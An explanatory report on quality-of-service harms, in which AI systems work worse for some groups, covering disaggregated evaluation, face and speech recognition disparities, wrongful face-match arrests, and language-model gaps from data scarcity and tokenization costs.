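# Quality-of-service harms: AI systems that work worse for some groups and languages

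## What a quality-of-service harm is and how it is measured

A quality-of-service harm occurs when an AI system works less well for some people than for others. In a 2020 study by Kane, Guo and Morris, a wheelchair user complained that the face-verification software on a Windows computer "won't recognize me but it will recognize my cat". *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) reprints the remark. The software usually worked if the user got out of the wheelchair and onto the floor. The product worked worse for this customer than for others, even though nobody had refused them a job or a loan.

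Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software toolkit for checking AI systems, defines a quality-of-service harm roughly as a system working less well for one person than for another, even if it neither extends nor withholds any opportunity, resource or information. In an allocation harm, by contrast, a system withholds these from a group, typically in hiring, school admissions or lending. In a representational harm, a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, as when a search engine leaves out Cahokia when asked about historical sites near St. Louis. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) still used a 2017 scheme that contained only allocation and representational harms, and the face login fits neither well.

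Fairlearn's developers define harms by their effects, regardless of cause or intent. A gap in performance may come from prejudice in the training data, too few examples or the design of the system, and these causes are hard to tell apart and often make each other worse. For this reason, the developers also avoid the word "bias" when they describe what their software does.

One failure can cause several kinds of harm. Suppose an employer asks applicants for recorded video answers and transcribes them with software. If the software garbles the speech of people with a certain accent, those applicants receive a worse service. If the employer then ranks candidates by transcript, those applicants also lose a chance at a job, which is an allocation harm. If the garbled text makes them look inarticulate, it also feeds a stereotype. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical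 Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, name job-application videos as a setting where degraded service can both stigmatize people and lead to allocation harms. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, make a similar point about wages, which can become unequal when employers build language models into jobs and the models help speakers of some dialects less.

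Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 works on harms from algorithmic systems and found three forms of quality-of-service harm. Alienation is the frustration, anger or sense of exclusion people feel when a technology fails because of who they are. Increased labor is the extra effort some groups must make to get the same result as others. Service or benefit loss means that these people get less value from the product, or none. The examples of all three come from users of voice technology. One resented a product for which "I have to change how I speak and who I am". Another described adjusting their speech to get a clear response, and a third had a message come out meaning the opposite of what they intended, which took up someone else's time. Increased labor is the hardest of these to measure, because any error rate counts a user who slows down, suppresses an accent and gets a clean transcript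 as a success.

Wang and colleagues applied the same categories to 76 publications on disability and tagged 175 instances of harm. Quality-of-service harms were the largest group. They included fingerprint readers that can fail for people with tremors and face recognition that works poorly when a blind user holds their head at an unexpected angle to the camera. The review also adds a pattern that Shelby and colleagues do not list, in which an institution replaces a support that works, such as a human sign-language interpreter, with a cheap automatic service that meets the legal minimum but not deaf people's needs. The tally cannot show how often disabled people meet such failures in daily life, because it reflects what researchers chose to write about and 72 of the 76 publications came from the venues of a single computing society.

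The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of some 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, has a separate subdomain for these harms, 1.3 "Unequal performance across groups", in the domain "Discrimination & Toxicity". The repository's page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines the subdomain as cases in which the accuracy and effectiveness of AI decisions and actions depend on group membership. In these cases, design decisions and biased training data lead to "unequal outcomes, reduced benefits, increased effort, and alienation ...". The last three items correspond closely to the forms in Shelby and colleagues. Unlike Fairlearn's definition, this one includes causes, so on a strict reading a gap counts only if it can be traced to design or data. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) allows a risk to fall into more than one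 domain, so a face login that fails wheelchair users could also go under subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness".

### Averages, groups and gaps

Measuring the harm starts with disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. The invented figures below describe 1,000 attempts by owners to log in to their own devices with their faces.

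| Group | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

The system's average failure rate is 2.5%, but it locks out darker-skinned women one time in five. They make only 5% of the attempts, so their failures add just one percentage point to the average. Looking at one trait at a time also understates the problem, because the rate is 4% for all women and 6.5% for all darker-skinned people. The full problem appears only in the rate for the intersectional group, meaning a group that combines two or more traits.

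Suresh and Guttag recommend reporting each group's results alongside an average that gives every group equal weight, which in this example would be 6.25%. They also recommend confidence intervals. With 10 failures in 50 attempts, a standard 95% interval for the failure rate of darker-skinned women runs from about 11% to 33%. Each added trait divides the sample further, so an evaluator looking for badly served intersectional groups soon has too few test cases for those groups.

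A single error rate may also hide what kind of error a group suffers. In face recognition, a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, which can lock an owner out of a phone. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, which can lead to a wrongful arrest when police rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes several such arrests. A measure may also suit some groups less well than others. Engineers commonly score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. But Wang and colleagues point out that punctuation mistakes in captions hinder deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than spelling mistakes do, and a count of wrong words does not capture that. A study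 of practitioners, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that business priorities shaped the choice of metrics and favored some people, such as customers, over others, such as marginalized groups.

Evaluators commonly compare two groups' error rates using the absolute gap, which is the difference between the rates, or the relative gap, which is the ratio of one to the other. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of one group's requests and 4% of another's, and a new version lowers these rates to 1% and 2%. The absolute gap halves, from 2 percentage points to 1, so in 10,000 requests from each group, the worse-served group now has 100 more errors than the other instead of 200. The relative gap stays at 2, so a request from the worse-served group is still twice as likely to result in an error.

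The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the error rates had fallen to 0.5% and 1.5%, the absolute gap would still have halved, but the ratio would have risen to 3. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts errors or successes. In the original example, the success rates go from 98% and 96% to 99% and 98%, so the ratio of the lower to the higher moves from about 0.98 to 0.99, and the groups look nearly equal both times. Checking a claim that a gap has closed therefore requires both groups' error rates, before and after. The Fairlearn software computes both differences and ratios, but its guide links quality-of-service harms chiefly to another criterion, bounded group loss, which limits each group's average error.

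### Where gaps come from

Suresh and Guttag first identified six points at which harm can enter a system, then seven in their revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. The three that matter most for disputes over unequal performance are the training data, the labels and measurements, and the test set.

A model learns little about people who seldom appear in its training data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures from India and Pakistan in several categories, including "bridegroom". Even a perfectly representative dataset may contain too few examples of a small group for the model to serve it well, because a group that makes up 5% of the population would make up only 5% of the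 data.

Labels and measurements can be less accurate for one group than for another. When self-reported pain is a symptom of a condition, doctors misdiagnose women or miss the diagnosis more often than they do with men. For women, a recorded diagnosis is therefore a poor measure of who has the condition, and a model trained on these records learns to repeat the doctors' mistakes. Testing may not reveal the problem, because if the test labels come from the same clinics, a case that both the doctor and the model miss counts as a correct answer.

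The makeup of the test set matters because developers tune their systems to do well on it. Darker-skinned women appear in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common face benchmarks. Suresh and Guttag use these figures to explain how the commercial systems in the 2018 audit Gender Shades could have appeared to perform well. A system that failed on every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A would lose only 4.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. The poor performance on darker-skinned women probably came from the training data, but developers who tested on these benchmarks had little reason to look for it.

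These sources need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women to the training data, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that judges job candidates, but it doesn't help, because the model learns from human ratings that underrate women, and more of those ratings repeat the same bias.

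### Choosing the groups: the case of skin tone

The size of a gap also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. For face recognition, the Federation of American Scientists finds it unclear whether to compare Black people with white people or darker skin with lighter skin. Black and white people can differ in facial structure as well as skin tone, and Black Americans may have a different mix of traits from East Africans. Researchers do not yet know which of these features produce the errors. Skin tone has the advantage that annotators can estimate it from a photograph, but *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing image-recognition systems, warns against using skin tone as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

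For a long time, skin tone was usually measured with the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. *Skin Deep* (2023) traces the scale to Thomas Fitzpatrick's work on sunburn, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that it grew out of work on mostly white populations. It describes how skin responds to the sun and was not designed to test cameras or software. *FACET* rejects it because it has too little variation among darker tones and has proved unreliable for labeling images. When one category covers a wide range of dark skin, its average error rate can hide a failure that affects only the darkest skin. People with darker skin also tend to find the Fitzpatrick categories less inclusive than the alternatives, according to evidence cited in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*.

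Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies colorism, designed a ten-shade replacement. BusinessWorld's *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias* reports that Monk had felt dehumanized by cameras that failed to detect his face. He chose the shades after extensive fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, according to the Harvard Gazette (2022). Google released the scale in 2022 for anyone to use. It covers a broader range of skin tones and classifies skin by its appearance rather than by how it burns.

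The Monk scale still relies on annotators' judgment. Apparent skin tone changes with the lighting of a photo, and people disagree about it, so *FACET* collects labels from three annotators, lets each choose several shades, and keeps the spread instead of a single value. There is also no special reason to use ten points. When a reviewer of *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) asked why ten would be better than another number, the researchers replied that they had studied only how well people can use this particular scale. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) argues for a quantitative measure with more than one dimension, since skin varies in hue as well as lightness. A study that finds no gap between two Fitzpatrick types might still find one among Monk's shades, and both results would be correct.

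Better measurement scales and more narrowly defined groups make performance gaps easier to see, but researchers still disagree about whether progress in AI closes these gaps, whether more data would close them, and whether equal performance is the right goal.

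## Do the gaps close as systems improve? Evidence from faces and voices

One view is that performance gaps are early defects. A developer trains a system on whatever photographs or recordings are easiest to get, auditors find the groups it fails, and the developer fixes the problem in a later version. Face recognition errors have roughly halved every two years for decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that pace, a group with twice the average error rate would reach today's average in two years.

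The opposing view is that gaps persist because developers build systems for the majority and test them on the same group. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined the technical reports behind 16 speech recognition systems and found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in them took any account of accent. A developer who never tests an accent will not notice when a new version handles it worse.

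### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence for the optimistic view concerns software that guesses whether a face is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. The error rate for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, the rate for darker-skinned women was above 20% with one product and above 34% with the other two; random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

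*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, fifteen months after the original measurements. All three companies had released new versions by then. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the worst-served and best-served of four groups (darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men).

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
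|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points. The companies could not have tuned their products to the test photographs because they did not have them. The Federation of American Scientists attributes Microsoft's improvement to better-balanced training data.

The re-audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out. Their products still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This suggests that public criticism did more than general progress in the field to improve the other three companies' products. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody ran the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too.

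These results are also weak evidence about face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence against face recognition, even though face recognition works differently. They ran their own tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates software that developers submit voluntarily.

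### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Face recognition software reduces each photograph to a set of numbers and computes a score for how similar two sets are. The operator chooses a threshold, and any pair whose score reaches it counts as a match. Almost all operators use one fixed threshold for everybody. But photographs of two strangers from one group may tend to score higher than photographs of two strangers from another. One possible reason, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, is that the training data contained too few faces from the first group.

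Even a modest shift in strangers' scores has a large effect on the number of false positives, because the threshold lies far above most of those scores. In an invented example, strangers' scores in group A follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above their average. About 1 pair in 32,000 then produces a false positive. If scores in group B follow the same curve but average one standard deviation higher, about 1 pair in 740 produces one, or 43 times as many. A higher threshold would reduce false positives in group B, but the software would then fail more often to recognize people who are who they say they are.

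Grother and colleagues measured such differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and they were higher for women than for men. Several algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits the explanation that the differences come from training data.

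False negative rates mostly differed by factors below 3. These errors depend heavily on image quality. NIST cites a camera that underexposes dark skin and one that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people. A user can usually correct a false negative by trying again.

Most algorithms in the 2019 tests had gaps between groups. But a few developers submitted highly accurate programs for searching databases, and Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference between groups in those programs' false positives.

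### Face recognition in 2025

Accuracy has improved much since then. On NIST's test with pairs of good frontal photographs, the rate of missed matches fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, with the false positive rate held constant, but large relative gaps between groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in NIST's March 2025 results, the most accurate system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about 1 in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about 1 in 15,000).

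The ratio of 358 may be misleading for several reasons. NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio compares two groups at opposite extremes. Error rates for such narrow groups are noisy, and their ratio is even noisier. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries. Some false positives may also be clerical mistakes. If an official files a visa photograph under the wrong name, the software can correctly match two pictures of the same person and still be marked wrong.

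Broader comparisons give smaller ratios. Across the ten best systems, false positives were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The product of these ratios is about 300, so noise alone probably does not explain the 358. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, estimated that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He gave this estimate privately to the report's writers, not in a published test, and his company sells the technology. However, NIST's photographs are not a sample of the images that any particular customer's system processes.

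The trend depends on the vendor. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had top-ranking systems and had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their relative gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed records. Absolute gaps generally shrank because total errors fell.

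For unlocking a phone, the shrinking absolute gap may be all that matters, but it is less reassuring for surveillance images, where errors are far more common. The system that was best at matching mugshots missed about 1 match in 500 on those images, but about 1 in 30 even on images from an airport-style kiosk. The size of the gaps in police work is unknown because nobody has a large collection of poor-quality images with reliable identities and demographic labels. The Federation cites some evidence that the gaps grow as the task gets harder.

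### From a bad match to an arrest

Police investigating a brutal assault on a security guard had a grainy picture of a hooded man with his face partly hidden. They ran it through face recognition software, which returned Christopher Gatlin as a possible match. Officers then steered the guard towards identifying Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper, and arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail, and it took two years to clear his name.

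The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at "over a dozen". The figures are compatible because the Federation gave a minimum for arrests that followed a misidentification, while CBS News counted arrests "linked to" the technology, a looser test. Cases can also take years to come to light. Police arrested Richard Dillon, the man in the CBS News story, in 2023, when he says he was more than 300 miles from the crime. He joined a lawsuit only in June 2026. Over a dozen is therefore the best current figure, and the true number is probably higher.

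Some people argue that police conduct matters more than error rates, and the way investigators search strongly supports this argument. They often set no similarity threshold, so the software returns the most similar faces in the database, perhaps 50, whether or not the suspect is among them. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in the software's false positive rates are then immaterial, and that the outcome depends on how people handle the list. Police have shown witnesses a single photograph instead of a lineup, and have arrested people with convincing alibis. One detective, whose surveillance image was too poor to search with, used a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson instead because the suspect seemed to look like him.

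Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who, he says, had him arrested for check fraud solely because of a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. That principle would apply even if the software worked equally well for everyone. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the facts.

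Rules on use have not always prevented such arrests, however. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department already treated matches only as leads. New York's police have a similar rule, but they still arrested Trevis Williams after a witness picked him from a lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the witness had first described. A search returns people who resemble the suspect, so a witness then picking out the same person is weaker evidence than it seems. Human checking is also less reliable than it sounds. Some research finds that current software outperforms the typical person at matching faces, and people are worse at recognizing faces of other races.

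Error rates matter more directly where software raises alerts on its own. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to flag suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or expelled customers because of false matches. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. In the police cases, careless investigation explains more of the harm than unequal accuracy does, but it does not explain why most of those arrested were Black. The software may be responsible, and so may the makeup of police databases, since a group with more faces in a database will also have more false matches.

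### Speech recognition and African American English

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) compared systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers in North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and Rochester, New York, and 42 white speakers in California. They drew 2,141 short clips from each group's interviews, matched for the speaker's age and sex and for clip length.

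The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five systems had a gap, including Microsoft's, which was the most accurate (0.27 versus 0.15). Black men had the highest error rate, at 0.41. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the clips from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

To find the cause, the researchers compared error rates on 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". The rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the gap. The researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because they had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. The systems also made more errors on speakers who used more features of African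 American English.

One weakness of the comparison is that the Black and white speakers came from different recording projects. The North Carolina interviews date from 2004 and were on cassette tape. Comparing identical phrases does not solve this problem, because a poor recording can cause transcription errors even when the words are the same. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), which also compares speech from two separate collections, acknowledges that recording quality and transcription habits may contribute to its results. Koenecke and colleagues thought such differences unlikely to change their main findings. Their data give this view some support, since the Washington interviews were recorded digitally in 2016 and still had a median error rate of 0.31, compared with 0.18 and 0.15 at the two California sites.

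*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of the problem by using one collection from one region, in which everyone read the same list of words. Averaged over four commercial systems as they stood in 2022, the error rate was 20% for Black speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Chicano speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. With these better controls, there was still a gap between Black and white speakers, but the ratio of their error rates was 1.3 instead of 1.8, and IBM's system showed no gap. With only four speakers in each group, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Reading from a list also brings out fewer features of a dialect than conversation does, so this design may understate the gap.

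### Newer systems and other accents

Developers can reduce a gap by fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on the kind of speech it handles badly. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes software that picks out recordings of African American English for this purpose. Fine-tuning on these recordings cut one recognizer's gap between African American English and mainstream American English by 39%.

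Madden, Stone and colleagues achieved a larger gain in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025). They transcribed about 42 hours of Jamaican songs by hand and used them to fine-tune Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Without fine-tuning, the largest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 0.89 on the songs. A smaller version reached 0.40 after fine-tuning on 20 hours and 0.30 after 40 hours. Whisper's rate on standard English is about 0.05, but the two rates are not directly comparable because background music made the songs harder to transcribe. The formula they fitted to their results implies that each doubling of the data removes about 17% of the remaining errors. If that held indefinitely, the same model would need some 30,000 hours to reach 0.05.

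Fine-tuning can also fail. *WAXAL* (2026), which presents a collection of African speech recordings, reports a word error rate of 1.10 for Whisper after fine-tuning on Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar. A rate above 1 means more errors than spoken words. In about 87% of the test clips, the model got stuck repeating short fragments.

These are special efforts, and users of ordinary products get whatever the general model can do. Metzger and colleagues tested whether general models had improved for speakers with accents. In October 2026 they reported results for 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used for testing. In each set they compared the accent with the highest average error rate to mainstream American English or, in one set, standard southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish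 English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English.

The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap widened again with the latest releases. New systems sometimes did far worse than older ones. On English spoken with the accent of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than the version of Whisper that came before it.

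The study is good evidence against the idea that gaps close by themselves, but it has limits. A newer system was often a different company's product with a different purpose. Meta built MMS to cover many more languages, so its poor result does not mean any one product got worse. With only 16 systems, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and the test could easily miss a slow improvement. Most of the accents belonged to people who speak English as a second language. African American English was not included, so it is still unclear whether the gap Koenecke and colleagues found has closed in the newest systems.

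In both face and voice systems, gaps have shrunk, sometimes quickly, where developers measured them and worked on them. General progress has not reliably narrowed the gaps without that work.

### What failures cost users

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of less-represented American dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a voice system misunderstood them, 83% repeated themselves and 27% imitated the assistant's way of speaking. Half said they stopped using the technology. One respondent on the Gulf Coast described putting on "my white voice" for Siri, and another in Atlanta felt "inadequate speaking my own first language". Many blamed themselves even though they knew the designers had not had them in mind. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*,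 had also found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

Liang and Wassink recruited volunteers and had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants. The percentages therefore describe what these users do, but not how much extra work their dialect causes them.

Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, point out that Caribbean callers to emergency services may shift under stress from standard English towards creole, which speech recognition handles worst. Software that transcribes these calls could then fail when the caller most needs help. Their proposed system would have a human dispatcher listen at once when confidence in the transcript is low and the caller's voice shows signs of distress. They have not yet tested it on real Caribbean emergency calls.

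When Liang and Wassink asked people whether they would give recordings of their voices to improve the systems, three-quarters of those who answered were willing, despite their experiences.

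## Would more data close the gaps between languages and dialects?

Donated recordings and texts would help most if the gaps came mainly from missing data. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, that seems to be true of languages with very little text online. A shortage of data explains much less of the gap for Spanish, which has plenty of text, or for dialects of English. The causes there include how developers split text into pieces, how they train a model after its initial training on web text, and whose judgments they train it on.

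### The shortage of text

Language models learn mostly from the web, and English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) measured how closely a model's ability in a language follows the amount of text available in it. They grouped 101 languages by their share of the tokens (words and word fragments) in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then gave models pairs of sentences that differed in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model got a pair right if it assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so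 guessing would score 50%. The table averages the scores of the largest model from each of six families.

| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% |

This is strong evidence that differences in training data explain the gaps, though the test covers only one part of grammar. The bottom group also includes dead languages such as Gothic, so its score is a poor measure of what living speakers experience.

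Several projects collect language data that the web lacks. Masakhane, a network of African researchers and speakers, had published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages by 2020. Members of the network then built a collection of translated news in 16 languages. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), Adelani and colleagues found that the best way to adapt a large existing model to a new language was to train it further on a small number of good translations. Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects donated speech, had more than 20,000 hours of checked recordings in 124 languages by early 2024. For Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere, about 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or edited roughly 204,000 examples of instructions and answers in 65 languages.

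Aya has only about 3,000 examples per language. Such a collection can teach a model to follow instructions in a language it has already been trained on, but it cannot replace billions of words of ordinary text. Cohere later built TinyAya, a small model trained with an emphasis on low-resource languages. Chen and Jumelet found it competitive for its size, but it still scored 62% on the languages with the least text and 98% on those with the most.

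### Why some languages cost more

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes, the units computers use to store text. It finds the two neighboring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 pieces. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several. The script can add to the problem, because an English letter takes one byte but a Hindi or Amharic character takes three, so a rare character may need several tokens by itself.

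Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, and a company charges $5 per million tokens. Processing a million such sentences costs $100 in English and $300 in the other language. The extra tokens also take up more of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A window of 120,000 tokens holds 6,000 of the English sentences but only 2,000 of the others. Answers also take about three times as long, because the model writes one token at a time.

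Researchers call the ratio of the two token counts the tokenization premium. To measure it, they need texts with the same content in every language, and *Inherited Weights* (2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Petrov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023 by showing that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

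Newer tokenizers have reduced the number of extra tokens some languages need compared with English. The figures below, from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), show how many tokens a text takes for each token of its English version. Hinglish is a mixture of Hindi and English, and Sarvam-1 is a model built for Indian languages.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Hindi | Marathi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
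| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.28 |
| Sarvam-1 | 68,096 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.49 |

Sarvam-1 has the smallest vocabulary and the lowest premiums for Hindi and Marathi, so what goes into the vocabulary matters more than its size. It also has the highest premium for Hinglish, which suggests that favoring one kind of text can raise the premium for another.

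The premium remains high for many African languages. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 19 of them with English on 11 tokenizers. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88, but it was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara written in the N'Ko script. The best tokenizer for these languages, Gemma 4's, had an average premium of 2.38. These figures are only approximate cost ratios because they compare tokens per word. This overstates the extra cost of Zulu, which often expresses in one word what English says in several.

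Script explains part of the pattern. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, among languages with few speakers, those in Latin letters tend to have low premiums and those in other scripts high ones. But *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with accent marks for tone, takes 2.37 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Bengali, which has its own script, takes 1.56 times as many.

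Data and design are hard to separate because a tokenizer learns its vocabulary from text. But the developer chooses that text and then keeps the vocabulary fixed, so publishing a million pages of Amharic next year will not make an existing model any cheaper to use in Amharic.

### When a model knows more than it uses

More text would also help little if a model already had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Chen and Jumelet tested for this by asking models directly which of two sentences was correct. Llama 3 assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability 79% of the time, but chose it only 57% of the time when asked. Gemma 4, a newer model, did slightly better when asked.

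This result does not explain the gaps in low-resource languages, because the hidden knowledge showed up mainly in languages with plenty of text. In low-resource languages, the models often scored close to chance and had little hidden knowledge. The basic test still underestimated their knowledge somewhat, since a short introductory phrase in the language itself raised accuracy, most of all in low-resource languages.

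Post-training can also weaken a model's grammar. In this stage, developers teach the model to follow instructions and give answers people like, mostly with examples in widely used languages. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 points in the languages with the most text and 2.8 points in those with the least. But the languages with the least text had been only 15 points above chance, so they lost about 18% of that margin, compared with 7% for those with the most. The loss varied greatly between developers' methods. Across all languages, TinyAya lost 1.4% of its margin above chance and Gemma 4 lost 31%.

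Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, tested reasoning instead of grammar. They gave four recent models five kinds of puzzle in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. In one, the model follows a sequence of keys through a set of rooms. In another, it ranks players from the results of their matches. Software builds puzzles of any length from a few template sentences. Native speakers checked the translations of these templates. The full test used 20 levels of difficulty and about 140,000 prompts.

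The models scored close to 100% in every language on easy puzzles and nearly always failed on the hardest. The gaps appeared on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the ranking puzzle, at the difficulty where the gaps were widest, Gemini 3 Flash was 19 points less accurate in Japanese than in English, and 35 points less accurate in Telugu. A fixed test that has become easy can miss such gaps. On MGSM, an older set of math problems, an earlier Gemini model was only 1.2 points less accurate in Telugu than in English, and translation errors could explain a difference that small.

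The near-perfect scores on easy puzzles show that the models could handle the wording. Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps overall, which fits the idea that a lack of data causes the gaps, since they probably have less training text than the other languages. But Gemini 3 Flash also scored 28 points lower in Chinese and 48 points lower in Japanese on the rooms puzzle, and both languages have plenty of text. Most of the models reasoned in English even when the question was in another language, and Jain and colleagues suspect that switching between the two languages causes mistakes. They saw no sign that models with more uneven token counts had larger gaps.

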